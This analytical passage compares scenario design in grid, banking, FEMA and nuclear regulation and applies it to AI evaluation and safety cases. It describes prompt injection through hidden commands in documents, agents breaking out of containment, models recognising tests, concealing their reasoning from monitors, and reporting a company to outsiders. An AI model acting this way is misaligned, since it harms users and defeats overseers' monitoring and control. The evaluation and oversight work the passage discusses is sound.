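Switching off safeguards changes what the test measures. Suppose a model completes 40 percent of attacks without filters, and the filters block 95 percent of attempts. With the filters on, a single attempt succeeds 2 percent of the time, because 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. The 40 percent figure applies if someone steals the model or finds a reliable way past the filters, while the 2 percent figure applies to one attempt by an ordinary user. A persistent user who varied the request 50 times would have about a 64 percent chance of success if the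 attempts were independent, but a much lower chance if the filters recognised every version. Evaluators therefore need to report the results with and without safeguards, along with the number of attempts.

A regulator could choose among these settings by starting with a particular attacker. One profile might be a criminal group with $10,000 to spend on computing, one experienced hacker, ordinary commercial tools and no access to the model's internal files. Another might be a well-funded state with far more money, hackers and tools, and possibly a stolen copy of the model. Writing such profiles into a rule would work much like the Federal Reserve's guides. Developers would know roughly what to expect, and could not make a test easier by quietly cutting the time or tools available.

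A profile should specify a budget instead of a fixed number of attempts. With a budget of $10,000, the criminal group can make 100 attempts at $100 each. If the price falls to $10, it can make 1,000, and a rule that still required only 100 would be much milder than the threat. The Federal Reserve avoids a similar problem by measuring house prices against income.

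## One scenario for everyone or scenarios fitted to the local footprint

A scenario that severely tests one organisation can be trivial for another. The Southeast's coldest three-day average, 0.6°F, would be ordinary winter weather in central Canada. Regulators can deal with this by letting each organisation write scenarios for its own footprint, but they then lose some of the consistency that was a main reason to have a list.

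### The arguments for local and common events

EPRI made the broadest case for local scenarios. It told FERC that hurricanes and floods often arrive without extreme heat or cold, so scenarios should reflect the threats in each planning area, including those that could happen together. A coastal utility might then study a hurricane followed by flooding, while a mountain utility might study ice and high winds.

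Other commenters wanted the heat and cold events to vary by location. Trade associations warned that universal benchmark events would be hard to implement. Several western power organisations asked NERC to allow for differences in climate and in each network's layout and electrical behaviour. American Electric Power wanted each planning coordinator, the organisation that coordinates grid planning for an area, to develop its own events, with regional bodies helping small coordinators that lacked the resources or expertise.

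FERC rejected this because most heat and cold events extend beyond any one planner's footprint. In an invented example, utility A studies a freeze that leaves it 1,000 megawatts short while its neighbour B has mild weather and can send 1,500 megawatts. B studies a different freeze, in which it is 800 megawatts short and A has 1,200 to spare. Both utilities pass because each can import enough from the other. A freeze that hit both as hard as the ones they studied would leave them a combined 1,800 megawatts short, with neither able to help the other.

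FERC thought a single event for the whole country was unlikely to work, because weather and its effects differ by region. It therefore left the design of the events to NERC, whose experts could tailor common events to each region. FERC had taken the same approach with solar storms, which can drive damaging currents through power lines.

FERC's original proposal also mentioned the possibility of having every region use an event of the same rarity, such as a 1-in-50-year freeze. That would fit the severity to the local climate, but neighbouring regions could still study different storms. For example, Texas and the region to its north might have had their 1-in-50-year freezes in different decades.

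### Where a wide area ends

FERC wanted planners to study effects over a "wide area" and asked whether to define that area geographically or electrically. A geographic area would include the places hit by the same weather, while an electrical area would include the parts of the network that depend on one another, even if their weather differs.

American Electric Power, Tri-State and the transmission owners in MISO's area preferred a geographic definition. The transmission owners argued that risks and the right responses vary from place to place, but noted that grid operators, FERC's planning regions and NERC's regional bodies all have different boundaries. Idaho Power preferred an electrical definition because it would better reflect how systems rely on each other. An area drawn around California's August 2020 heatwave, for example, might have left out the storm damage in the Northwest that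 limited the state's imports.

EPRI, PJM and the Lower Colorado River Authority wanted to use both geographic and electrical boundaries. EPRI explained that planners could use geography to work out the conditions at the start of the test, such as demand and available generation. They could then use electrical connections to choose the sudden faults to test under those conditions. This is the most convincing answer because a grid study has both steps and each needs a different kind of boundary. FERC left the choice to NERC and required only that the new standard clearly describe how to draw the boundaries.

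The size of the planning organisations also affected who could do the studies. FERC counted 66 planning coordinators in the United States. Of these, 59 were in NERC's western and southeastern regions, including some small cities and counties. Arizona Public Service and the MISO transmission owners doubted that a single planner could see enough of the surrounding grid to study a regional freeze. FERC agreed that large coordinators, or groups of them, should build the models. It rejected a proposal to use reliability coordinators, who oversee the grid in real time, because long-term planning requires different tools and skills.

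### The zones in TPL-008-1

NERC divided the map into zones. The planning coordinators in each zone must agree on one heat event and one cold event, which they can take from NERC's library or develop themselves. The requirement has no voting rule or procedure for breaking a deadlock, so a single coordinator could probably block an event that all the others wanted. A coordinator whose area spans several zones must reach agreement in each one.

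The later steps leave more room for local judgement. The coordinators in a zone agree on a process for turning the two events into models of the future grid. Each responsible planner then chooses the equipment failures it expects to have the worst effects on its own part of the network, and must be able to provide its reasons. Any corrective action plan covers only that part. The planner must send its results within 60 days to any organisation that requests them in writing and needs them for reliability.

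This division is sensible because neighbours share the weather, but each planner knows its own weak lines and transformers best. It works less well at the edge of a zone. Planners must make assumptions about demand, generation and power transfers outside their zone "as needed", but planners in the next zone may be studying a different freeze. Utilities A and B could still make their mistake if a zone boundary ran between them.

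### Hazards inside one footprint

Averaging temperatures over a zone can hide local extremes. Suppose a city counts for 80 percent of a zone's average and a mountain district for 20 percent. In one freeze the city averages 10°F and the mountains −20°F, so the zone's average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4°F. In another freeze the city averages 2°F and the mountains 12°F, which also gives 4°F, so the two events rank equally. If the coordinators choose the second, the mountain planner will test against a temperature 32 degrees warmer than one the district has already experienced.

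The zones also do not help with a hazard that affects only one planner, such as a river that floods three neighbouring substations. FERC had left such hazards out of the standard partly because they were local. A planner cannot easily include the flood among its chosen failures either, because NERC's categories cover only the loss of a single element or of two circuits on the same towers, not the loss of three substations at once.

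A small version of EPRI's proposal could fill this gap. Each planner would name the most serious hazard confined to its own footprint, study it and explain the choice. The regional bodies that already audit planners could check the explanation, but they would need to look closely because a planner might prefer a hazard that its grid already handles well.

### FEMA's move from national to local scenarios

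American emergency planners began with a common list of scenarios. In the mid-2000s the Homeland Security Council, a White House body, worked with federal, state and local agencies to develop fifteen scenarios for use at every level of government. They included a 10-kiloton nuclear explosion, attacks with anthrax and plague, and an influenza pandemic. The council intended them as the basis for national standards for measuring the country's preparedness.

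The aim was to use the smallest number of credible scenarios that would cover the range of things responders might have to do. This is reasonable for a national government, but an anthrax attack would probably have had little in common with the circumstances of a small town whose main danger is a river flood.

Planning became more local after a 2011 presidential directive. The directive told federal departments to work with "the whole community" on a national preparedness goal, according to *Presidential Policy Directive 8* from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA coordinates disaster response and gives states money to prepare. Since 2012, communities have used its standard method to identify and assess the threats they face, according to WaterISAC's *Overview and Methodology for Completing 2019 National Threat and Hazard Identification*.

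In the method FEMA (2024) describes, a state or community lists the threats and hazards that would challenge it most, drawing on experience, forecasts and expert advice. It estimates their effects in standard terms, then sets realistic targets for what it wants to be able to do. Each target has fixed wording, and the community fills in the numbers, such as how many local governments will review their building codes and how often.

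FEMA added the standard terms in 2018, six years after communities began using the method. That same year, Congress required a national assessment of preparedness gaps to help prioritise grants, and FEMA aimed to measure risk and capability the same way across the country. That would be hard if one state described a flood by the number of homes damaged and another by the cost of repairs.

Even with standard terms, the results are hard to compare because each state chooses its own targets. A state that aims to shelter 10,000 people and can shelter 9,000 has met 90 percent of its target. A state that aims for 40,000 and can shelter 20,000 has met only 50 percent, although it can shelter more than twice as many people. The *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* from GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports wide variation in how far selected states met their targets. Some of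 that variation may come from how ambitious the targets were.

The move to local lists is only partly to blame for this. GAO had already recommended in 2011 that FEMA collect more quantitative data on local capabilities, so the information was weak before the new method began. The local assessments also revealed some common weaknesses. Since 2013, states and other jurisdictions have consistently given disaster housing and cybersecurity some of their lowest ratings.

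FEMA eventually added a national list of scenarios, but local planners still choose their own hazards. For its 2019 national assessment, FEMA (2020) collected 59 threats and hazards from government plans and academic studies, then worked with experts to select the nine scenarios that would most challenge the whole country. This arrangement adds to local planners' already heavy workload. RAND, a research organisation, notes that FEMA has one process for assessing threats to a community's ability to respond and another for assessing hazards that could damage its buildings and infrastructure.

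### The footprint of an AI model

Five features of an AI model's footprint largely determine which scenarios matter: its tools, its permissions, its users, their languages and their sector. A model that can only draft an email can do less damage than one that can send it. An experienced pharmacist may spot a wrong dose that a patient would miss. Safeguards may also work less well in languages that were rare in the model's training data. The sector affects how much harm a mistake can do and which regulator, if any, will investigate it.

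The model's developer is best placed to test for dangers common to every use. It can switch off filters, study the model's internal workings and pay specialists to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A hospital using the model lacks the access and expertise for such a test, and having every hospital try would be wasteful.

The developer usually doesn't know what its customers will connect to the model. A test in a chat window may show that the model refuses to reveal personal information, but not whether it would still refuse with access to a hospital's records. The organisation that deploys the model knows which records the model can open, who checks its work and what staff do when it is unavailable. It may also have added its own instructions or filters, which can make the model safer or introduce new faults.

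So a good result at one level does not replace a test at the other. The developer could find that a model rarely mistranslates, while a hospital finds that its software cuts off the last line of every translated letter. A model could also pass all the hospital's tests and still give dangerous help to a skilled attacker.

Developers also use their own models internally. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had tools and permissions that ordinary ChatGPT users do not have. A developer therefore needs to test its internal deployments as well as the model it sells.

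### The call for AI stress tests in British finance

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, to run AI-specific stress tests at the level of the financial sector. The committee wanted firms to be ready for market shocks driven by AI, and accused the regulators of waiting to see what would happen.

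Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable. The Bank was already studying a range of ways AI could affect the economy and markets, and planned to cover them in its wider stress tests. It was also working to include AI in cyber and operational tests. Breeden did not announce a separate AI stress test or give a date for these additions.

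Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises the main points of the FCA's reply. They include a service in which firms can experiment with AI and possible new work on AI-assisted cyberattacks, but no AI-specific stress test. The committee therefore got agreement that such testing is valuable, but no commitment to the test it had asked for.

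A good argument for putting AI into existing tests is that a separate test might have had little to measure in 2026. Breeden reported that financial firms did not yet appear to use the more advanced forms of AI in ways that threatened the whole system, although she expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly. But without a date or a published scenario, banks have less reason to collect the data a later test would need.

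Some risks also extend beyond any single bank, as a freeze extends beyond a single utility. If many banks use similar AI agents to trade, each agent may sensibly sell when prices fall, but together they could push prices down much further. A test inside one bank would not detect this, because it would take other traders' behaviour as given. The Bank of England is working with foreign authorities on simulations of how AI agents might move together.

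Banks may also depend on the same supplier. The committee wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would let regulators oversee the services they provide to the financial sector. By April the government had not designated any companies, though it expected to make its first decisions that year.

The finance industry has produced something between a national scenario and a local one. A taskforce from a group of firms and public authorities has published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI technology. Firms can use these in their own tests, much as grid planners in a zone all test against the same freeze but choose their own equipment failures.

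### One core test in a hospital, a bank and a coding service

Suppose a hospital, a bank and a service that writes software all use the same AI model. An AI regulator chooses a common core of scenarios, the developer runs them, and an independent evaluator repeats a sample to check the results. One core scenario tests how often the model follows a command that an attacker has hidden in a document it reads.

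Each organisation then runs that scenario in its own system and adds one of its own:

| | Hospital | Bank | Coding service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Read patient records and draft letters | Read invoices and prepare payments | Edit and run code without approval |
| Core scenario in local form | A referral letter contains a command to leave out an allergy | An invoice contains a command to change the payee's account | A software package contains a command to send out passwords |
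| Local addition | The model translates a dose into a language that no one on the ward can read | Thousands of customers ask whether a rumour about the bank is true | The model has to repair a fault in a customer's live database |
| Who chooses the addition | Senior clinicians and the hospital's IT staff | The bank's risk department | The service's security team and its main customers |
| Who checks | The health regulator | The bank supervisor | An auditor approved by the AI regulator |

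The developer finds that the model obeys 4 percent of hidden commands. At the hospital, a doctor reads every draft and catches nine out of ten of the resulting errors, so 0.4 percent of the attacks succeed. The bank's software blocks 98 percent of payments to unfamiliar accounts, so about 0.08 percent succeed there. At the coding service, nobody checks the model's work as it goes along. If it opens five poisoned files during one job, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18 percent.

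The developer's figure is therefore too high for the hospital and the bank and much too low for the coding service. All three can still use it to compare this model with a rival's before they add their own checks. Without the common core, a low figure from the bank could mean that the model was good, that the bank's software was good, or that the bank had chosen an easy attack.

The core also saves work. Suppose 1,000 organisations use the model, the core takes 200 hours to run, and each organisation's local tests take 20. The total would be 220,000 hours if every organisation ran everything, but 20,200 if the developer ran the core once and each organisation ran only its local tests.

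Each organisation chooses its own additional scenario, so it may choose an easy one. The regulator could require a written reason for the choice, as NERC does for equipment failures, and let the checker demand a different scenario. It could also set standard terms for reporting results, to avoid the difficulty FEMA had early on. Small clinics would need help, as small grid planners do. A group of clinics with similar systems could share one scenario and one specialist.

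The regulator would also have to run one scenario itself. If the developer suddenly withdrew a faulty model, the hospital, the bank and the coding service would all lose it at once. They might all plan to switch to the same rival developer, and each plan might work when tested alone. The regulator would need to collect the plans and add up the demand to find out whether the rival had enough computing capacity for all of them.

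## Starting from the damage instead of the cause

A hospital that suddenly loses its AI model has to manage without it, whatever the reason. A regulator can test this with a cause-neutral scenario, which specifies the damage but not the cause. In a reverse stress test, the organisation also starts from a bad outcome, but has to work out what could produce it. Either method can prepare organisations for some hazards that nobody has listed.

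### The default of a bank's largest counterparty

The Federal Reserve requires large banks that do a lot of trading or hold securities for clients to assume, on top of the recession, that their largest counterparty unexpectedly defaults. They must count the loss in the first quarter. A counterparty is the other side of a bank's trades, such as a hedge fund that has borrowed securities. The scenario doesn't specify why the counterparty defaults. Fraud, a cyberattack or a bad bet on interest rates could each make the fund default and leave the bank with the same unpaid claims.

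The regulator still has to decide how much damage to assume. The Federal Reserve assumes that a bank loses 90 percent of its exposure to the counterparty. On a $5 billion exposure, that is a loss of $4.5 billion, compared with $3 billion if the assumed loss were 60 percent. One commenter on the 2026 scenarios asked the Federal Reserve to reconsider the 90 percent figure or publish the data behind it, and the Federal Reserve said it would consider the point along with its wider rule changes.

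The exclusions also bring back judgements about causes. In the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve excludes the United States, other governments rated AA- or better, certain international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, and qualifying central counterparties, which are clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers. It excludes the highly rated governments because they are less likely to default. When banks rate a government differently, it uses the median rating so that one bank's generous rating cannot remove a risky counterparty from the test.

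The exclusions are sensible in a test that helps set capital requirements, since no bank could hold enough capital to withstand a default by the United States. But the test therefore does not measure the effect of a clearing house failing, which could hit many banks on the same day. The scenario also assumes that only one of each bank's counterparties defaults, although a market crash could cause several to default.

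### Nuclear plants without power

In March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down because operators could not keep them cool.

American regulators already had a rule for such a loss of power before Fukushima. *Loss of all alternating current power*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), covers a "station blackout", in which a plant loses alternating current from both the grid and its own generators. The rule applied largely regardless of the cause, but Fukushima called two of its assumptions into question. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the rule required each plant to cope for only a specified time and assumed that only one reactor at a multi-reactor site would lose power.

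The NRC issued new orders to existing plants after the accident and made them a general rule in *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019). "Beyond design basis" means worse than the conditions the plant was built to withstand. The current text, the eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, requires operators to plan for losing all alternating current together with normal access to the water or air that carries heat away. The plans must work across the whole site and keep the reactor core and spent fuel cool, with outside help, either indefinitely or until the plant can manage without emergency measures. These requirements address both of the older rule's assumptions.

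This part of the new rule, however, covers a loss of power only if an external natural event causes it. A separate part covers the loss of large areas of the plant to explosions or fire. A cyberattack that cut the power would not clearly fall under either part, though the same pumps and generators would presumably help.

Operators must give the emergency equipment reasonable protection, but only against natural phenomena as large as those assumed in the plant's original design. A much larger flood could therefore ruin the emergency pumps along with the permanent ones. So the plan depends partly on somebody's estimate of the worst flood, the kind of estimate a cause-neutral scenario is supposed to make less important.

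### How much one kind of damage can cover

One scenario can cover many hazards when they disable the same few functions. An earthquake, an ice storm and a flood can all cut off the power a nuclear plant uses to cool its fuel, and the fuel overheats if nobody restores cooling. Operators can prepare for a loss of power without knowing which hazard will cause it, even if it is one they have never heard of.

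Planners still have to list the functions a plant depends on. If there are three, such as power, cooling water and staff access, the plant can lose one or more of them in seven ways (2³ − 1). With ten functions there are 1,023 ways, so planners have to select combinations much as they would select hazards. They can also omit a kind of damage, as Spanish planners would have done in 2025 if they had listed only power shortages and not excessive voltage.

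Cause-neutral scenarios are also poor at testing prevention. A health service could prepare for half its staff to be absent, which would help in a pandemic or a transport strike but would do nothing to slow an infection. Poor preparation for slowing an infection was one of the British government's main failings before Covid-19. The cause may also obstruct the response, for instance when a flood closes the road needed to deliver emergency generators. Planners therefore still need some scenarios with specific causes.

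### The ECB's 2026 exercise

In 2026 the ECB specified a loss and asked 110 banks to each design a geopolitical scenario that would cause it. It published the results in *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026).

The required loss was a fall of at least 300 basis points (3 percentage points) in the bank's core capital ratio. The ratio measures mainly shareholders' money as a share of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. A bank that started at 15 percent would have to find a scenario that took it to 12 percent or lower. The ECB based the figure on past crises. In EU banking sectors that lost capital in a given year over the last 15 to 20 years, the median fall was about 225 to 250 basis points. About a fifth of the banks chose a larger fall than the minimum.

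Banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would offer new support. They also had to describe the effects on their cash and operations, and how they would respond. To limit the extra work, the ECB let this exercise replace a stress test banks would otherwise have submitted that year.

The most common triggers were military conflict, disrupted supply chains, sanctions, loss of economic confidence, political instability and cyberattacks. A bank could combine up to five. About a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East, including closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Gulf's oil exports. Others chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a trade dispute between China and the United States, or tensions around Taiwan.

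Most banks expected the damage to come mainly through the wider economy, with borrowers failing to repay their loans. Losses were concentrated in sectors such as farming, manufacturing, construction and transport. Interest rates fell in some scenarios and rose in others, and some scenarios combined a recession with high inflation. This single exercise therefore gave the ECB a variety of scenarios that the Federal Reserve's single recession does not provide. Cyberattacks were the most common operational problem, named by 86 banks, but operational effects did not count towards the 300 basis points.

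Fighting broke out in the Gulf in late February 2026. According to KPMG, a consultancy that advises banks, most banks had chosen their scenarios well before then, and many had modelled a sharp rise in energy prices. But the conflict also disrupted supplies of helium, urea and synthetic polymers, and few banks had enough data to work out which of their borrowers would suffer. So even banks that had anticipated the conflict could have missed part of the damage.

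### What the ECB found weak

The ECB judged that most banks had translated their scenarios into losses in an economically sensible way, but that some had used rather crude methods. Some simulations had no clear connection to the loans most exposed to the chosen events, and in a few banks' models, loan losses moved in an unexpected direction. Some banks also assumed they could keep expanding through the crisis.

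Liquidity, a bank's ability to meet withdrawals and other payments, was a common weakness. The ECB tracked the ratio of liquid assets to the cash a bank might need over 30 days of stress. The median fell from 186 to 163 percent over the year, still far above the minimum of 100. Several banks projected hardly any strain on their cash despite losing much of their capital, although the two problems have often occurred together in past crises.

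The choice of outcome matters a great deal in a reverse stress test, as Silicon Valley Bank shows. If its managers had worked backwards from a fall in official capital, they might have studied bad loans instead of rising interest rates, because most of the bank's bond losses did not count towards that measure. If they had started from the loss of a quarter of deposits in one day, they would have had to ask what could frighten depositors and which bonds the bank would have to sell.

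The ECB also compared the banks' plans for limiting the damage:

| Planned action | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Suspend dividends or cut other payouts | 59% |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% |
| Sell portfolios or other assets | 40% |
| Raise new capital | 22% |

Each plan looked reasonable on its own, but if 40 percent of banks tried to sell loans in the same crisis, there would be few buyers and prices would fall. If half of the banks stopped taking on new business, companies that needed credit might fail, which would increase the banks' losses. Some plans also relied on selling loans or shares at prices that the bank's own scenario made unlikely. No bank could have known how much its plan overlapped with the others, because only the ECB had all 110.

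### Whether banks chose convenient scenarios

A bank may choose a disaster it can easily survive. The fixed target rules out the simplest way of doing this, which is to choose a mild scenario that reduces capital by only 100 basis points. Banks also had little to gain from an easy scenario, because the ECB (2026) said in its press release that the results would not change its capital guidance, the amount it expects banks to hold above their binding requirements.

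A bank can still make itself look safer than it is by choosing an implausibly extreme scenario. Suppose Bank A's model predicts that its capital ratio will fall by 0.5 percentage points for each 1 percent fall in national output, while Bank B's model predicts a fall of 0.2 points. According to these models, output would have to fall by 6 percent for Bank A to lose 3 points, and by 15 percent for Bank B. Bank B might be that strong, but if its true sensitivity is the same as Bank A's, a 15 percent fall in output would lower its capital ratio by 7.5 points.

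The ECB found that some banks needed much larger shocks than others to cause the specified damage. It warned that if a bank needed a statistically implausible shock, the bank might carry little risk or its model might not be sensitive enough. A supervisor could tell which by running the same shock through an independent model of each bank.

The evidence supports part of the objection. Some banks were too optimistic about their cash, growth or remedies, though they evidently did not all pick the same comfortable scenario. It is hard to say how much of this optimism was deliberate. KPMG reports that smaller banks often have no staff who can do such analysis, which would explain many of the errors. However, KPMG sells advice to banks, so it has an interest in saying this.

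The second objection, that nobody can compare the results, is correct for capital. Every bank had to lose at least 3 points, so the size of the loss does not show which bank is safer. In 2026, supervisors could still compare the quality of the analysis, the size of the shocks and the proposed remedies. The ECB warns against comparing the exercise with the EU-wide stress tests, in which all banks face the same scenario. Those tests take place every two years and the ECB runs a different kind of test in between, so supervisors do not have to choose one method.

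ECB supervisors will discuss the weaknesses found in these comparisons with each bank. They may also count poor stress testing against a bank when they assess its governance in their regular review, which could raise its binding capital requirement. A bank therefore has a reason to do the exercise well, but it is not automatically penalized for reporting a frightening scenario.

### Working back from missed benefit payments

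The same reasoning can help people who evaluate AI systems. Suppose a government office uses an AI agent to update the records from which it pays welfare benefits. The harm to avoid is that 100,000 people miss a month's payment. The evaluators start there and ask what would have to happen first:

| Condition | How to test it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to make a damaging change to many records | Run it on a copy of the system with confusing rules, hidden commands and faulty updates | 1 in 10,000 jobs |
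| It has permission to make the change | Check its actual permissions, including temporary ones | 20% of jobs |
| Checks miss the change before payday | Insert bad changes and count how many get through | 5% |
| Staff cannot restore the records or pay people another way in time | Hold a recovery exercise | 10% |

If the agent does 50,000 jobs a year, it attempts about five damaging changes. Multiplying by the other figures gives 5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 harmful events a year, or one every 200 years. The evaluators can also see that reducing the share of jobs with permission for bulk changes from 20 to 2 percent would lower the risk by a factor of ten, whether the danger came from a criminal, a misunderstanding or a flaw in the model's training.

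The first condition still depends on a list, because the result reflects only the confusing rules and hidden commands that the evaluators thought of. They can avoid this by assuming that the agent has made a damaging change, which makes the scenario cause-neutral. Based on the figures in the table, 0.5 percent of such changes (0.05 × 0.1) would end in missed payments.

That calculation assumes that the last two safeguards fail independently. But a bad change that the checks miss may be copied into the backups. If recovery then fails 80 percent of the time, harm follows from 4 percent of damaging changes, and the overall estimate rises from one event in 200 years to one in 25. The evaluators would have to leave a bad change undetected for several weeks and then try to recover, because testing the checks and the backups separately would not reveal this dependence.

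They could also miss a whole branch. If a chatbot wrongly told people that they no longer qualified, thousands might stop claiming even though every record was correct. The chatbot would need no access to the payment system, so none of the safeguards in the table would apply. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, identifies a similar problem in developers' safety policies, arguing that AI may contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, through a long chain of causes, or through several models acting together. Working back from the harm helps only if somebody thinks to look for routes like these.

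### Safety cases

AI developers have begun to use safety cases, a related method from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release. The writer of a safety case starts from a claim, such as "this model will not cause serious harm outside the laboratory", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Each smaller claim, if true, rules out a step that the harm would need, so the structure resembles that of the benefits example.

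Safety cases still require developers to name hazards. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies in 2025, quotes Anthropic's commitment to an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate and relevant risks from models with misaligned goals and then explains how the company has reduced them. This argument would omit any risk that Anthropic's staff had not identified.

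On 28 September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI published its own proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced them.

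Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, that the September guidelines cover three technical safeguards. Alignment training should make a model less likely to attempt harm, containment should stop it from reaching outside systems, and monitoring should alert staff in time. All three would generally have to fail for a model in training to cause serious harm outside the company.

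The guidelines also require a second team member to look for holes in the argument and write a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Unlike the ECB's supervisors, these reviewers work for the company whose case they are judging, and they can't compare it with cases from rival companies. OpenAI does plan to give an internal oversight body access to the documents and to give auditors enough access to check them.

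### The assumptions behind OpenAI's argument

The argument for alignment relies on a model behaving the same way when it does not think anyone is testing it. OpenAI plans to track whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour. Evaluators can also disguise a test, but if the model recognises it anyway and hides this, they may wrongly conclude that it would behave just as well outside the test. No test has ruled this out. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and argued that current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after deployment, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. OpenAI partly agrees, writing in November that it could not yet fully rely on alignment and that it depended more on containment and monitoring during training.

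OpenAI can test containment more directly. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. But a model may become more capable during training, so the tests cannot rule out that it will find a route the earlier models missed. OpenAI had already tightened its network restrictions and begun continuous security testing in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The next month, an agent still got through a gap in those restrictions and sent a query to a public chatbot.

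Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under the September guidelines, training also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The automatic stop is a good safeguard when the cause is unknown, because nobody has to understand the model's behaviour before the run stops.

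However, it works only if there is an alert. Bu reports that the guidelines call for monitors that catch most known types of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI can measure that with examples it already has, but the result is little help in estimating how often the monitors would miss a new type. The monitors also rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays claims by unnamed sources that some advanced internal models have concealed their reasoning or written misleading explanations. If that is right, a monitor could miss the danger even if it read all the reasoning a model wrote.

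The three safeguards could also fail together, like the checks and backups in the benefits office. For example, a model that can recognise a test might also be better than most at hiding from a monitor. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers that back each other up, and says it evaluates whether the combination is sufficient. One way to test the combination would be to assume that alignment has failed, train a model to misbehave, and see whether containment and monitoring stop it. This model might be clumsier than one that had learned to deceive on its own, so stopping it would still leave some doubt about the safeguards.

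In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but worried that they rely on listing risks. He doubted that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also wanted OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That would help with the first condition in the benefits example, because evaluators who record only actual damage will underestimate how often a model tries to cause it.

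Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection. Nuclear engineers can concentrate on a few functions because a reactor core generally won't melt as long as it stays cool. But AI developers have no comparable function they could protect to prevent every kind of serious harm. For instance, a model can talk people into dangerous decisions in ordinary conversations without escaping its containment.

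## Searching for unlisted failures and estimating how many remain

No single safeguard blocks every route to serious harm, so AI developers also have to look for failures that nobody has listed. In open-ended testing, they search for anything that goes wrong instead of checking for one specified failure. The results can help testers estimate how many failures they have missed, but can't prove that none remain.

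### From human red teams to automated auditors

In human red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave. A tester might ask for help with a crime, rephrase the request after a refusal, then hide it in a story. Colleagues try to reproduce any failure and work out what caused it. Good testers can notice problems that no checklist mentions. For example, experts who tested OpenAI's sycophantic update before its release found it slightly off. But the work is slow, especially if the model can use tools, because someone has to build a realistic setting and read long transcripts.

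Developers now use other models for much of this work. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool in which one model, the auditor, tests another, the target. A researcher first writes a "seed", a short description of a situation. In one seed, a hospital administrator asks the target to review a patient's case. The files show that managers shut down AI systems that recommend expensive treatments. The target is also able to switch off the software that monitors it.

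The auditor plays the administrator, invents the files and simulates the result of every command. If the target refuses, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 scales, including one for deceiving the user. Researchers read the most worrying transcripts and revise their seeds.

This process can reveal behaviour that researchers then study in more detail. While running varied seeds, Anthropic noticed that models sometimes tried to report a fictional company's wrongdoing to outsiders. Follow-up experiments found that some did so even when the company's actions were harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

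The search is limited because people still have to supply the seeds, and the auditor will probably find a hazard only by accident if nobody writes a seed about it. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic situations from scratch, though good at producing variations. The first release had 111 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version, has more than 170.

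### How well the judge agrees with people

Once researchers know which behaviour worries them, they can measure how often it occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second Anthropic tool for this. A researcher describes one behaviour, and models then work out what counts as an example, write situations that might produce it, hold the conversations and score them from 1 to 10.

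Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom by instructing models to show ten different quirks. They did not tell the models running and scoring the test about these instructions. For each quirk they generated 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with the ordinary one, and repeated this three times. Bloom clearly separated the two models for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

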